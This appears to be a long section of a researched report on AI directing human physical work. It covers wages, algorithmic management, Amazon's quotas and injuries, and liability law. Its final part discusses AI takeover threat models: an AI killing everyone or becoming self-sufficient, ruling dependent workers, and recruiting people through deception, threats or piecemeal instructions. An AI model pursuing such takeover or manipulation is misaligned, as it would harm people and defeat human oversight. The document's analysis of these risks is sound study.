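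Crowding may show up in hiring figures before it shows up in wages. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so an influx of applicants would probably lead first to longer queues for apprenticeships and lower starting pay. Average pay could even rise for a while if companies stopped hiring beginners, because the remaining workers would be more experienced. The clearest sign of crowding would be starting pay falling in manual jobs as more former office workers moved into them.

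### Owners of AI, tools and land

Workers could earn more than before and still fall behind the owners of the equipment they use. Suppose the 50 manual workers in the square-root example share a fixed stock of tools and vehicles. As in the earlier estimates of output under AI direction, doubling the number of workers then raises physical work only about 1.6-fold. The owners of the tools and vehicles receive a third of the income from physical work. The table compares incomes before AI with incomes when AI supplies 126 units of cognitive work, which is just enough to return a manual worker's pay to its old level.

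| Group | Income before AI | Income with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50 office workers | 25.0 | None left |
| Manual workers (50 before, 100 after) | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Owners of tools | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Owners of AI | 0 | 50.0 |
| Total output | 50.0 | 100.0 |

Output has doubled, but the 100 workers together earn 33.3 instead of 41.7. Those who already did manual work earn the same as before, while each former office worker earns a third less. The tool owners' income has doubled, even though they bought no new tools, because twice as many people now need the tools.

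High returns like these attract investment. Korinek and Suh model a sudden advance that lets AI do many new tasks before there are enough chips to run it. The chips earn very high returns at first, and wages fall as each new chip replaces some workers. Once chips have replaced everyone in those tasks, adding more raises wages and lowers the return on chips, until they earn no more than other machines. Large profits for the owners of AI could therefore be temporary, provided that competitors can build more AI.

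The supply of land and minerals is limited. When Korinek and Suh give a fixed resource like these 10% of total income, wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its scarcity value after 25. This happens even if automation continues at its usual pace and some tasks always remain for people. Korinek (2024) points out that land was the scarce resource before the Industrial Revolution, when most people earned just enough to live on. Labour then became scarce and its returns rose about 20-fold. If AI is abundant and people do the physical work, landowners could regain some of their old advantage, especially if they own mines or sites with a good electricity supply.

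The division of income may also affect who holds political power. Thompson and colleagues warn that shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer be paid what they add to output. All the wage calculations above assume that workers are paid this amount.

### Poorer countries

The models by Kording and Marinescu, Korinek and Suh, Restrepo, and Bara each describe a single economy, so they leave out what happens between countries. In the square-root example, for instance, output doubles from 50 to 100 when AI supplies 100 units, and the owners of the AI receive half. If they live abroad, the country's own income is still 50, so its workers are no better off even though they produce twice as much as before.

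Countries that earn money by exporting office work, such as customer service or programming, could do worse. They would lose those sales to AI, and their former office workers would look for manual jobs in places that may already have more workers than tools. Countries where most people farm, build or repair things have fewer office jobs to lose. They could gain if AI cheaply gave novice mechanics, for example, the help that now requires an expensive expert.

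Robots have to cost less than local workers to replace them, so people could keep doing the physical work for many years longer in Lagos than in Los Angeles, though at Lagos wages. New factories with AI-directed staff might raise those wages. The factories would also put pressure on manual workers in rich countries who make goods for export. Plumbers and nurses in those countries would be safer because their work has to be done on the spot.

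Two things could weaken that protection. Rich countries short of manual workers might admit more migrants, who would earn more than at home but hold down local pay. Good robot bodies could also arrive before good software to control them, and a person in Manila could then fix a pipe in Munich by operating a robot remotely.

### Taxes, investment and shared ownership

Economists who model this scenario mostly favour giving manual workers more physical capital, such as tools and machinery. Kording and Marinescu propose subsidising it in sectors such as construction and hospitality. Their baseline equations imply that doubling physical capital would raise the wage after full automation by about a third. Bara suggests investing in better tools and in exoskeletons, which are wearable frames that support the body and might let someone who has spent thirty years at a desk carry plasterboard.

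But robots are physical capital too, so a subsidy that covered them would speed up the replacement of the workers it was meant to help. A government could restrict the subsidy to equipment that needs an operator, though that distinction would be hard to maintain, since new software might allow a crane to run without its operator.

Taxing AI is even harder to get right. A tax on replacing workers might support wages, but a tax on the total amount of AI would reduce them. In the square-root example, cutting AI's work from 400 units to 200 lowers the manual wage from 1.0 to 0.71. Kording and Marinescu doubt that a tax could separate the two effects. They suggest taxing online substitutes for in-person services, at least while automation is under way. This would protect demand for manual work but reduce economic output.

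Governments could also slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation within 20 years, a government that cared only about wage growth would start slowing automation after year 14. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output would be small at first but would eventually reach almost everything the economy could have produced. During the robot lag, a delay would be most useful if it gave investors time to provide tools for the newcomers. A delay would also be hard to maintain if other countries went ahead with automation, as Binder argues about bans on robots.

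Other proposals would compensate people for the fall in pay instead of preventing it. Wage insurance, which Kording and Marinescu mention, makes up part of the difference when someone who has lost a job to AI takes a worse-paid one. It is well suited to a period when robotics lags behind AI, because manual jobs would exist but might pay a former accountant much less than she used to earn. It would not help people who couldn't find a job or were too frail for physical work.

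Restrepo considers a later period, when most income goes to the owners of computing power. He suggests either a universal income funded by those gains, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns widely. Either would protect people even if their physical work were no longer needed. But a government can most easily tax or share what lies within its borders, so a country without data centres would need a claim on computing power owned by others.

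## What working under AI direction does to workers

AI direction would change workers' pay, how much they need to know about their jobs, and how easily they could refuse an order or leave. Some economists expect AI guidance to open skilled trades to people who haven't had years of training. Critics expect employers to shift decisions from workers to software and treat workers as interchangeable. Some evidence already exists, because many employers use algorithmic management, which is software that assigns, times, monitors and evaluates people's work.

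### Two ways to guide a mechanic

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes two hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The Automator directs a technician through cameras, microphones and heat sensors on her hard hat. She needs only basic skill with tools and a willingness to follow directions, and the developers hope to replace her with a robot eventually. The Assistant is for trained mechanics, who send it photographs, test data and their own notes. It recommends tests and repairs that they need experience to carry out, and it gives them practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots.

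American aircraft mechanics earned a median of $79,000 in 2024, and certification takes training and federal exams. An airline with the Automator would no longer have to pay for that expertise. Acemoglu and colleagues think mechanics' pay would then fall, even if robots never managed the manual work and airlines hired more people. The novice who replaced a pump seal with a headset's help was using something close to the Automator. The Assistant would instead make a mechanic's training more useful, though it might also let beginners compete for difficult repairs.

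Even optimists don't expect AI to make training unnecessary. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) argues that AI guidance could let people with foundational training make decisions now made by doctors, lawyers and engineers. He points out that a nail gun saves a roofer time but is dangerous in a hobbyist's hands. His argument therefore supports giving a nurse or an electrician harder work, but it offers much less support for having a former accountant do skilled physical work by following AI instructions through a headset.

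Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, use two office jobs to show that automation's effect on workers depends on which tasks it takes over. Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic, which left accounting clerks with the harder problems. Over about four decades, their wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Scanners and stock software took over the difficult part of an inventory clerk's job and left the counting and shelving. The number of inventory clerks rose by 175% and their wages fell by 13%. Full AI direction would affect most trades the way this software affected inventory clerks, with lower pay for experienced workers but more openings for newcomers.

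The economist Joshua Gans objects in *WTF is pro-worker AI?* that he can't tell from the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues what pro-worker AI is. Their categories partly support his objection, since they call a technology unambiguously pro-worker only if it creates new kinds of expert work, such as servicing spacecraft, and they count the Assistant as a mixed case. But even without the label, the two mechanics' tools differ clearly enough, because only one of them needs the worker's judgement.

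### Taylor's slide rule

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, described the principle behind the Automator half a century ago in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. He explained how employers deskill a job by moving its planning elsewhere. His main example is the engineer Frederick Taylor, who began experimenting with metal cutting at the Midvale Steel Company in 1880. A machinist had to choose the speed, the depth of the cut, the shape of the tool and much else. Taylor counted twelve variables and spent 26 years testing them, cutting up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each job. From then on, his machinists had to follow instructions instead of their own judgement.

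Braverman found three principles in Taylor's method. Managers collect what the workers know, keep the planning to themselves, and use their monopoly of knowledge to specify every task and how long it should take. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. Taylor was frank about the purpose, writing that his system would reach its full potential only when cheaper men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

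AI direction could do the same for many trades at once, and much faster, because developers could train the next model on recordings from workers' headsets. Taylor complained that a worker who found a quicker method had good reason to keep it secret, since sharing it might put his workmates out of work. A mechanic wearing a headset camera couldn't keep her method secret, because the camera would record it as she worked.

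Critics of Braverman answer that employers want profit, not control for its own sake, and sometimes earn more by giving workers training and freedom. Acemoglu and colleagues explain why an employer might still prefer control. Workers whose special knowledge is essential can claim a share of the profits, so a company may choose technology that makes them replaceable. It may do so even if total output falls, as long as the owners gain more from their larger share than they lose from the lower output. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn such a premium.

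### *Manna* and the reverse centaur

Brain's story *Manna* describes an extreme case, in which software directs fast-food workers through headsets. The software, also called Manna, spreads to shops, where it routes workers so that they never meet and staggers their breaks. When someone takes 4 minutes 10 seconds on a task with an industry average of 3 minutes 30 seconds, it tells him he was slower than average, and it fires those who are consistently slow. The Manna systems of different companies exchange performance records, so a worker who loses one job can rarely get another. Everyone with a headset earns the minimum wage.

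Brain's workers are powerless because many unemployed people could replace them immediately and every employer sees the same record, not just because they wear the headset. If employers were short of workers or could not share records, a worker who disliked Manna could leave for a competitor. The story shows well how these conditions reinforce each other, but as fiction it gives no evidence that they will occur together.

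The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow calls a person who assists a machine a "reverse centaur". In automation theory, a centaur is a person whom a machine assists, such as someone driving a car. His example, in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a December 2025 speech on the site Pluralistic, is the driver of an Amazon delivery van. Cameras watch the driver's eyes and mouth, and the software reports missed quotas to the boss. The driver is there because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the door.

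Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Enshittification Comes for AI* describes a simple test from Doctorow's later book: whether the person can switch the system off. Doctorow likes his car's lane-drift warning, which he can switch off, but the van driver can't switch off the cameras. The idea of the reverse centaur doesn't depend on Doctorow's claim in the speech that AI can't do people's jobs. The more an AI system can do by itself, the less reason an employer has to let the worker overrule it.

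### Refusing, leaving and bargaining

A worker's bargaining power depends largely on how much it would cost to replace her. Suppose a workshop loses $400 for each working day that a mechanic's job is vacant, and needs 60 working days to find and train someone. Losing her would cost the workshop $24,000, so it would pay a good deal to keep her. If a newcomer can put on a headset and start work under AI direction the next morning, the workshop loses at most $400.

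Leaving a job might become easier. A worker whose knowledge comes from the headset can move from pumps to wiring without retraining, and to any employer with a similar system. This helps her a lot when employers are competing for workers, but very little when former office workers are queuing for every manual job. A mechanic who has done 500 repairs without a fault could also use her record to ask for more money, but only if it belongs to her as well as to her employer and she can take it with her.

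Workers need to recognise that an order is dangerous before they can refuse it. The novice at the pump spoke up about the seized bolt, but if the system had told her to open a casing that still held hot water under pressure, she might not have known the danger. Under AI direction, teaching people to recognise danger may therefore matter more than teaching them to make repairs, though an employer who wants to save on training could easily cut both.

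### How common algorithmic management is

OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work* reports that 90% of companies in the United States and 79% in Europe use algorithmic management tools. These totals include ordinary scheduling programs, so they are a poor measure of how many workers take orders from software. Tools that evaluate workers were very common only in the United States.

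Managers mostly thought the software improved their decisions. But they also worried that nobody was clearly accountable for what it did, that they could not easily follow its logic, and that it did not protect workers' health well enough (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025).

FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024) reports on a survey of more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% experienced at least one form of algorithmic management, and they reported less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress. CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026) cites a survey by two European Union agencies in which 75% of participating workers were under constant time tracking. Surveys like these can't easily separate the effect of the software from the effect of the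 job, because warehouse work was already tiring and call centre work already stressful before employers automated their management.

### Quotas and injuries at Amazon

The most detailed evidence on physical harm comes from Amazon's internal research. Democratic majority staff on the US Senate HELP Committee obtained part of it and published it in *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024). Amazon measures how many items warehouse workers handle an hour and how long they go without scanning one. In jobs with numerical targets, software automatically sends warnings to the slowest 5%, and repeated warnings can end in dismissal.

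In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring workers' speed, suspended warnings about it and allowed unlimited unpaid leave. Injuries fell steeply. In a project called Soteria, an internal team then studied about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks to find out which of 42 factors explained the fall. The team found that faster work was associated with more injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. Every additional 15 hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

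The team recommended keeping the warnings suspended and giving people more time off. Amazon's leadership refused both and asked for ideas that would not slow the work. The team then calculated that pickers, who take goods from shelves, could handle 341 items an hour instead of 282 without more injuries. But this would require many more warnings, over seven times as much unpaid time off and a quarter more staff.

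Amazon disputes this account. In ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, a spokesperson says a second team examined Soteria's methods and found its conclusions invalid. The findings do call for caution because nobody assigned the warnings at random. Someone with a sore back may be slow before she gets hurt, in which case the warning would predict the injury without causing it. The pandemic also changed orders and staffing at the same time as the rules changed. The finding about time off is more useful to an employer, who can test a new leave policy at a few sites and compare them with the rest, as Soteria's team proposed.

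A second internal study, Elderwand, estimated that a picker can make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of lower-back injury rises, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. If each item takes one movement, a picker who handles 282 items an hour reaches that number in just under seven hours. The Senate committee found that Amazon never imposed this limit. Software that counts every item could easily stop a worker at 1,940 or send her to a different task. In a trial at one warehouse in 2021, moving pickers to another job for at least a quarter of the shift halved muscle and joint injuries.

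Comparisons with other companies are consistent with a problem at Amazon but can't show that quotas cause it, because Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in their equipment and the goods they handle. The committee found that Amazon's warehouse workers were nearly twice as likely to get injured as those at other companies' warehouses in each of seven years. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, puts Amazon's rate of serious injuries in 2024 at nearly twice that of its peers. Both used figures that Amazon reported to the government.

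### Drivers and cleaners

Ride-hailing supports both views of AI guidance. Navigation software removed the need to know a city's streets, and the platforms removed the need for a taxi licence. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the number of taxi and chauffeur drivers in the United States grew by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to those of other workers. They think ride-hailing probably explains both changes. It gave millions of people a new way to earn money, but it also made experienced drivers' street knowledge and licences much less valuable.

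The same software can also support workers or police them, depending on its settings. At a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest where many workers have disabilities, an assistant called Empowerment Companion gives cleaners their tasks one at a time, shows them how to remove a stain, and checks the result by camera. Amazon uses an app called Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that the two use similar technology for very different purposes. They can't say which design will become more common, or whether employers will find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

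Delivery riders on a platform in China have to phone customers to get into buildings, so deaf and hard-of-hearing riders completed fewer orders and got worse reviews. In 2024 developers added a tool that turns these riders' text into speech and the customer's speech into text. The gap in reviews closed, and the deaf and hard-of-hearing riders then did better than the others, probably because they had more experience. The tool is a good example of guidance that adds to a worker's skill, because it helped only with the phone calls and left the rest of the job to the riders.

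### Whether guided workers keep their skills

AI guidance could teach people a trade or keep them from learning it, and the best-known studies have produced differing results. Autor and Thompson cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-service agents who received suggested replies from an AI system. The system helped new agents mainly by letting them master the job faster. During outages, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had evidently learned something.

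A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that using AI may weaken a manual skill. Before experienced doctors began using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. After they began using it, they found one in only 22.4% of patients examined without the AI. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workloads may have contributed to the drop.

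Whether workers gain or lose skill may depend on what they do while the AI is helping. A customer-service agent reads each suggestion and decides whether to send it, so she sees hundreds of good answers and practises choosing between them. A doctor who waits for the screen to highlight a growth may stop searching. A worker who only carries out steps is closer to the doctor, though she at least practises the movements. A system designed to help her learn could ask for her diagnosis before giving its own, or leave out instructions she no longer needed. Both would slow the work at first, so an employer who expects her to leave within months has little reason to use either.

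### From timing the work to choosing each step

Evidence from warehouses applies only partly to work under AI direction, because today's systems mostly assign, time and rank tasks that workers already know how to do. A picker still decides how to bend and which hand to use. An AI system that watched her could also tell her how to lift, and change the plan when she got tired. Such guidance could prevent injuries if the system's owner gave it that goal. The system could also remove the small pauses that workers now take without asking, which seem to have protected people at Amazon when monitoring stopped.

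The risks also depend on the kind of work. Most injuries from picking come from repeating a movement thousands of times. A repair technician rarely does the same thing all day, but she works with electricity, pressure and heavy parts, and one wrong instruction could kill her. Time pressure would be especially harmful in repair work because the AI system depends on her to report what it can't sense. If it marked her as slow each time she stopped to describe a strange vibration, she would learn to stop reporting such things.

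Workers could reduce these risks by helping to design the systems. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes a laboratory exercise in which workers, managers and works council representatives negotiated over a new technology. They could agree on a design they thought would preserve the productivity gains and improve the jobs. The exercise was small and nobody had to work under the resulting design, but it suggests that some harmful features bring employers little benefit.

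### The law in December 2026

The European Union's Platform Work Directive is the most specific law on work directed by software. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone who works through a platform, and gives workers a right to an explanation. Platforms may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on employed workers. Where the facts show that a platform directs and controls people, the law presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. A platform that chose each of a worker's steps would find it very hard to prove that the worker was not an employee.

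Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A directive normally binds private companies only through such laws, so a courier whose government missed the deadline generally can't enforce the new rights against a platform yet. The directive also applies only to digital labour platforms, so it doesn't cover a factory that puts headsets on its own staff, though the factory still has to follow general rules on data protection and workplace safety.

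A global standard would take longer to have an effect. In June 2025 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, agreed to draw up a convention on platform work and scheduled the final vote for June 2026. The convention would bind only the countries that ratify it.

American workers' legal protection depends on their state and type of workplace. California passed the first law on warehouse quotas in 2021. It makes employers disclose their quotas and prohibits algorithms that interfere with rest, bathroom breaks or safety rules, according to Safety+Health's *New California law expands protections for warehouse workers*. Employers may not dismiss someone for missing an unsafe quota, and workers can ask a court to block such a quota. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed their own warehouse quota laws. These laws don't cover workers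 outside warehouses, such as technicians who repair pumps.

*Senator Markey Statement on Senate HELP Committee Report on Working Conditions* (2024) describes a bill in Congress that would have banned dangerous quotas nationwide. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Federal safety inspectors can already punish dangerous conditions, but in 2024 the maximum fine for a serious violation was just over $16,000, which is very little for a company of Amazon's size.

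### Who is liable when an instruction injures someone

Suppose an AI system misreads a pump's gauge and tells a novice worker to open the casing too soon, and hot water burns her arm. If she is an employee in the United States, workers' compensation insurance will usually pay her medical bills and part of her lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, she generally can't sue her employer. If she took the job as an independent contractor through an app, she probably has no such insurance and would have to prove that someone was negligent to get compensation.

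She could also sue the developer of the AI system. Makers of defective products can be liable in the United States even if they were careful, but courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The developer might argue that the employer used the system on equipment it was not designed for, and the employer might argue that it had no way to check the instructions.

European law will soon be clearer. Employers there must protect their workers' safety and can't pass that duty to an outside supplier. A new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. In complex cases, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult.

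The worker may still get the blame. In his speech, Doctorow describes a radiologist who has to approve an AI system's diagnoses faster than anyone could check them, and who is held responsible for the mistakes because she signed off on them. He borrows the term "accountability sink" for such a job. Something similar could happen in a hangar, where uncertified technicians work under a certified mechanic. If the mechanic had to supervise twenty people with headsets, she would be responsible for repairs she had barely seen.

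Much would depend on the headset recording, which could show whether the gauge read zero, what the system told the novice and whether she said something felt wrong. Her employer or the developer would hold the recording, so she would need a right to see it. Under the new European directive, a court can order a company to disclose such evidence once the injured person presents a plausible case.

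## Whether AI's need for human hands protects people

Workers under AI direction might have a great deal of power together, even though each has little alone. If an AI system killed everyone before robots could run power plants and chip factories, it would soon stop running. Workers could also refuse to work if they objected to what it was doing. But an AI system with good reason to keep people alive could still give them no say in how they live.

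### Why killing everyone would be self-defeating

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts answers that the AI would probably lose too, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes a very complicated supply chain, with only a few companies at each step and much of the knowledge in engineers' heads. The blogger apxhard, in *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, adds that an AI protecting itself would also have to protect its power supply, cooling water and the factories it relies on.

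Without people, an AI would have to keep the electricity on from the first day, but it would have several years to learn to make chips. AI Impacts considers it an unacceptable gamble for the AI to rely on untested skills. The AI could practise first, but people would notice it learning to run a chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. However, they might not take this as a warning, since companies have good commercial reasons to automate chip factories anyway.

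The argument also depends on the AI having long-term goals and judging its own abilities correctly. AI Impacts grants that an AI without such goals might not care whether it survived, but thinks it would have less reason to seize resources. An AI that overestimated its ability to run a power grid could still kill everyone by mistake.

Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and multiply itself if everyone died, rests on the same reasoning. Cotra writes that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or "they would be taking themselves down with us". She finds the milestone useful partly because an AI system trying to take over would have to become less dependent on people, and some of the steps might be visible to them.

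She doesn't think it is safe to wait for that milestone before taking precautions, because she expects a period in which people still do a few tasks and nobody knows how hard it would be to replace them. Extinction is also not the only outcome to fear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost their influence over civilisation, and AI's need for human hands would not prevent this.

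### Ruling people whose work is essential

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Human rulers have always depended on their subjects for physical work, such as growing grain.

An AI system might not need force to get people to work for it. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems without bodies could recruit human allies through genuine promises, deception or threats. Ordinary pay might be enough. On the website RentAHuman, far more people already offer to run errands for AI agents than the agents need.

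Stock's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book, imagines a mediocre AI that wants human servants and decides to convince people that serving it was their own idea. It would have them build power stations, make chips and mine rare earths. People already do all of this for companies that pay them, so it isn't evidence that any AI has such a plan. But it does show that people will supply what AI needs without anyone threatening them.

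AI Impacts replies that an AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant workers, who live in many countries and hold different beliefs. Winning them all over would be much harder than persuading a small group chosen for the purpose. This is a good reply if the workers must know what they are supporting, but AI direction weakens it, because someone who follows one instruction at a time may never see the whole project. The novice who replaced the pump seal might have refused if she had known what the data centre was computing, but she did not need to know that to do the repair.

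### Refusing to work

The power of a strike depends on how many people could replace the strikers. Suppose AI systems need 10 million workers with a skill that only 12 million people have. If just over 2 million of them (17%) refuse, some of the work will go undone. If AI direction instead lets any of the world's roughly 5 billion working-age adults do the same job, more than 99.8% of them would have to refuse to have the same effect.

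In practice, far fewer than 5 billion people could do any particular job, because many live too far away or lack the strength. But AI-directed labour still makes strikes harder.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of bargaining. If an AI can get the same help from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal, no matter how badly the AI needs the help. To do better, workers must either have something the AI can't get elsewhere or bargain as a single group. Experienced power-line technicians might manage this with an ordinary union, but warehouse pickers would need one that included almost everyone able to do the job.

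The same model shows how much people could gain if they did act together. In it, people and an AI divide the world's resources, and the AI behaves as if it had its own goals. Without people's help, the AI could still produce a fraction θ of its full output. An AI with no concern for people would therefore give up at most 1 − θ of the resources to keep them working. If people need a share x to be as well off as they were before AI, a bargain can benefit both sides only when x < 1 − θ.

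AI also makes x smaller by helping people get more out of the resources they have. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, if people become ten times as productive with their resources, they need only a tenth as much. Both sides could then gain from a bargain as long as the AI could produce less than 90% of its full output alone.

This condition does not depend on how capable the AI is, which favours the protective argument. During the robot lag, AI could become far more capable and still need human hands, so people could keep some leverage over systems much more intelligent than they are. Mohseni, by contrast, assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable.

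But the condition shows only that a good bargain is possible. Suppose people could keep working on 2% of the resources, and would be even worse off if cooperation broke down. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer them 2%. With the same tenfold gain in productivity, they would have 29% of the welfare they had before AI, even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

A breakdown could hurt people badly because they also depend on AI. Workers under AI direction would lose their income and instructions, and everyone would lose whatever services AI had taken over. Stock imagines a distant future in which AI runs the power, water and transport, then switches itself off, and 95% of people die within months. People today could manage without AI far better. A strike's outcome would depend on which side could hold out longer, so keeping hospitals and water supplies able to run without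 AI would strengthen the workers' position.

Once robots can do all the work, people have nothing left to withhold. Mohseni compares people in that position to horses and mules, whose numbers in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. People would then stay as well off as before only if they could still seriously hinder or harm the AI, or if it cared enough about them. Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that such an AI might leave people alone if it could get everything it needed without taking anything from them. But it could still make them poorer by outbidding them for land and energy.

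### How many people AI needs

Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today. She thinks the danger would change if that number fell to thousands or hundreds, because a few coerced people or willing defectors could then keep the AI running against everyone else's wishes. The table shows what fraction of the world's 5 billion working-age adults would have to cooperate, depending on how many people AI needs.

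| People AI needs | Fraction who would have to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 in 170 |
| 1 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5 million |

Almost any cause can attract one person in 5 million. Attracting one in 170 would take something closer to a mass movement or a large employer, and these people would also have to live near the right mines and power plants. A smaller workforce would be easier to coerce, too. Forcing 30 million people in dozens of countries to work would take the equivalent of several governments, while a thousand people could live on a single guarded site.

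Lee doubts that the number of workers could ever fall to thousands while AI still needed people, because the remaining jobs would be so widely scattered. He and Cotra may partly be counting different things, since Lee described a modern civilisation with many products and Cotra asked about an AI population "of reasonable size". A smaller AI population would need less electricity and fewer mines. But even a small chip factory needs people who can repair each kind of machine, so the number of workers would fall more slowly than the number of chips.

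The count should also include the people who support the workers. A thousand technicians need food, medicine and clothing, most of which other people produce. An AI could rely on stockpiles for a few years, but over several decades someone would also have to raise and train the technicians' successors. This supports Lee's doubts about a permanent arrangement with only a thousand people. It is a weaker objection to Cotra's worry, because the AI might need those people only until robots were ready.

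Cotra and Lee agreed that it would help to measure how much AI depends on human labor. Cotra proposes mapping everything that goes into producing AI, starting with how much of the work at the chip maker TSMC and in power production people still do by hand. Researchers would estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, then update the estimate as automation spread. Mohseni also recommends tracking AI's dependence on people as well as its capabilities.

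*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses public data to trace the links between organisations, from chip makers and the people who label data to the companies that sell AI products. The map could reveal where AI depends on a single supplier. It doesn't show how many people AI needs, because a company on the map might have ten essential technicians or ten thousand.

A useful count would also specify a period. Keeping existing data centres running for a week takes far fewer people than replacing their chips over six years, and expanding them takes still more. If the number of people needed over six years started at 30 million and halved every two years, it would take about 27 years to reach 3,000, or 13 if it halved every year. Even a rough annual count could show which rate is closer to the truth.

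### Self-sufficiency without robots

Counting workers would give little warning if AI became self-sufficient without robots. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that such an AI could rely on human infrastructure until it had developed its own, which might include biotechnology as well as robot factories. Cotra imagines that AI could eventually run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that would copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

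Machines like these would not need miners, truck drivers or chip factories. The number of people AI needs could then quickly fall from millions to none, even if robot hands were still poor. Lee agrees that enough highly intelligent AI systems would probably find some such technology, but he thinks it could take decades. Bacteria show that tiny machines can copy themselves, but not that anyone could build a version that runs an AI, or how many years of experiments this would take. People would probably do many of those experiments by hand, so AI would still depend on people in the meantime, though perhaps on a few hundred laboratory workers instead of millions of miners and electricians.

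### Rulers who need workers and soldiers

AI might also remain a tool that serves whoever controls it, in which case the danger would come from human rulers who no longer needed their people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need their labour, taxes and military service. A state that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

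Kulveit and colleagues expect this restraint to weaken as AI replaces people, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Citizens might still vote, but their government would lose less by ignoring them. Companies that grew rich from AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this future to countries that live off oil. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government with oil revenue can manage without educated taxpayers, and one with AI revenue might too. Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

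Resource wealth lets rulers neglect their people but doesn't force them to, and oil states have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were both very poor in the early 1970s. By 2010, child deaths had fallen from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxes on AI use, claims that most people in Oman, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

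While robots lag behind AI, a government would still need people to repair its roads and power lines. Drago and Laine expect people to keep earning money from manual labour until robots improve. But a government's other reasons to listen to its citizens could weaken sooner. An armed drone doesn't need a dexterous hand, so a ruler might replace many soldiers long before anyone could replace plumbers. The plumbers could still strike, but the ruler would have less reason to fear that the army would side with them.

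Tax revenue could also shift toward AI companies before robots arrive, if AI can easily substitute for physical work and its owners receive most of the income. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. A steep rise in the share from AI companies would be an early sign that a government needed its workers less. For comparison, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

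### Whether leverage can outlast the robot lag

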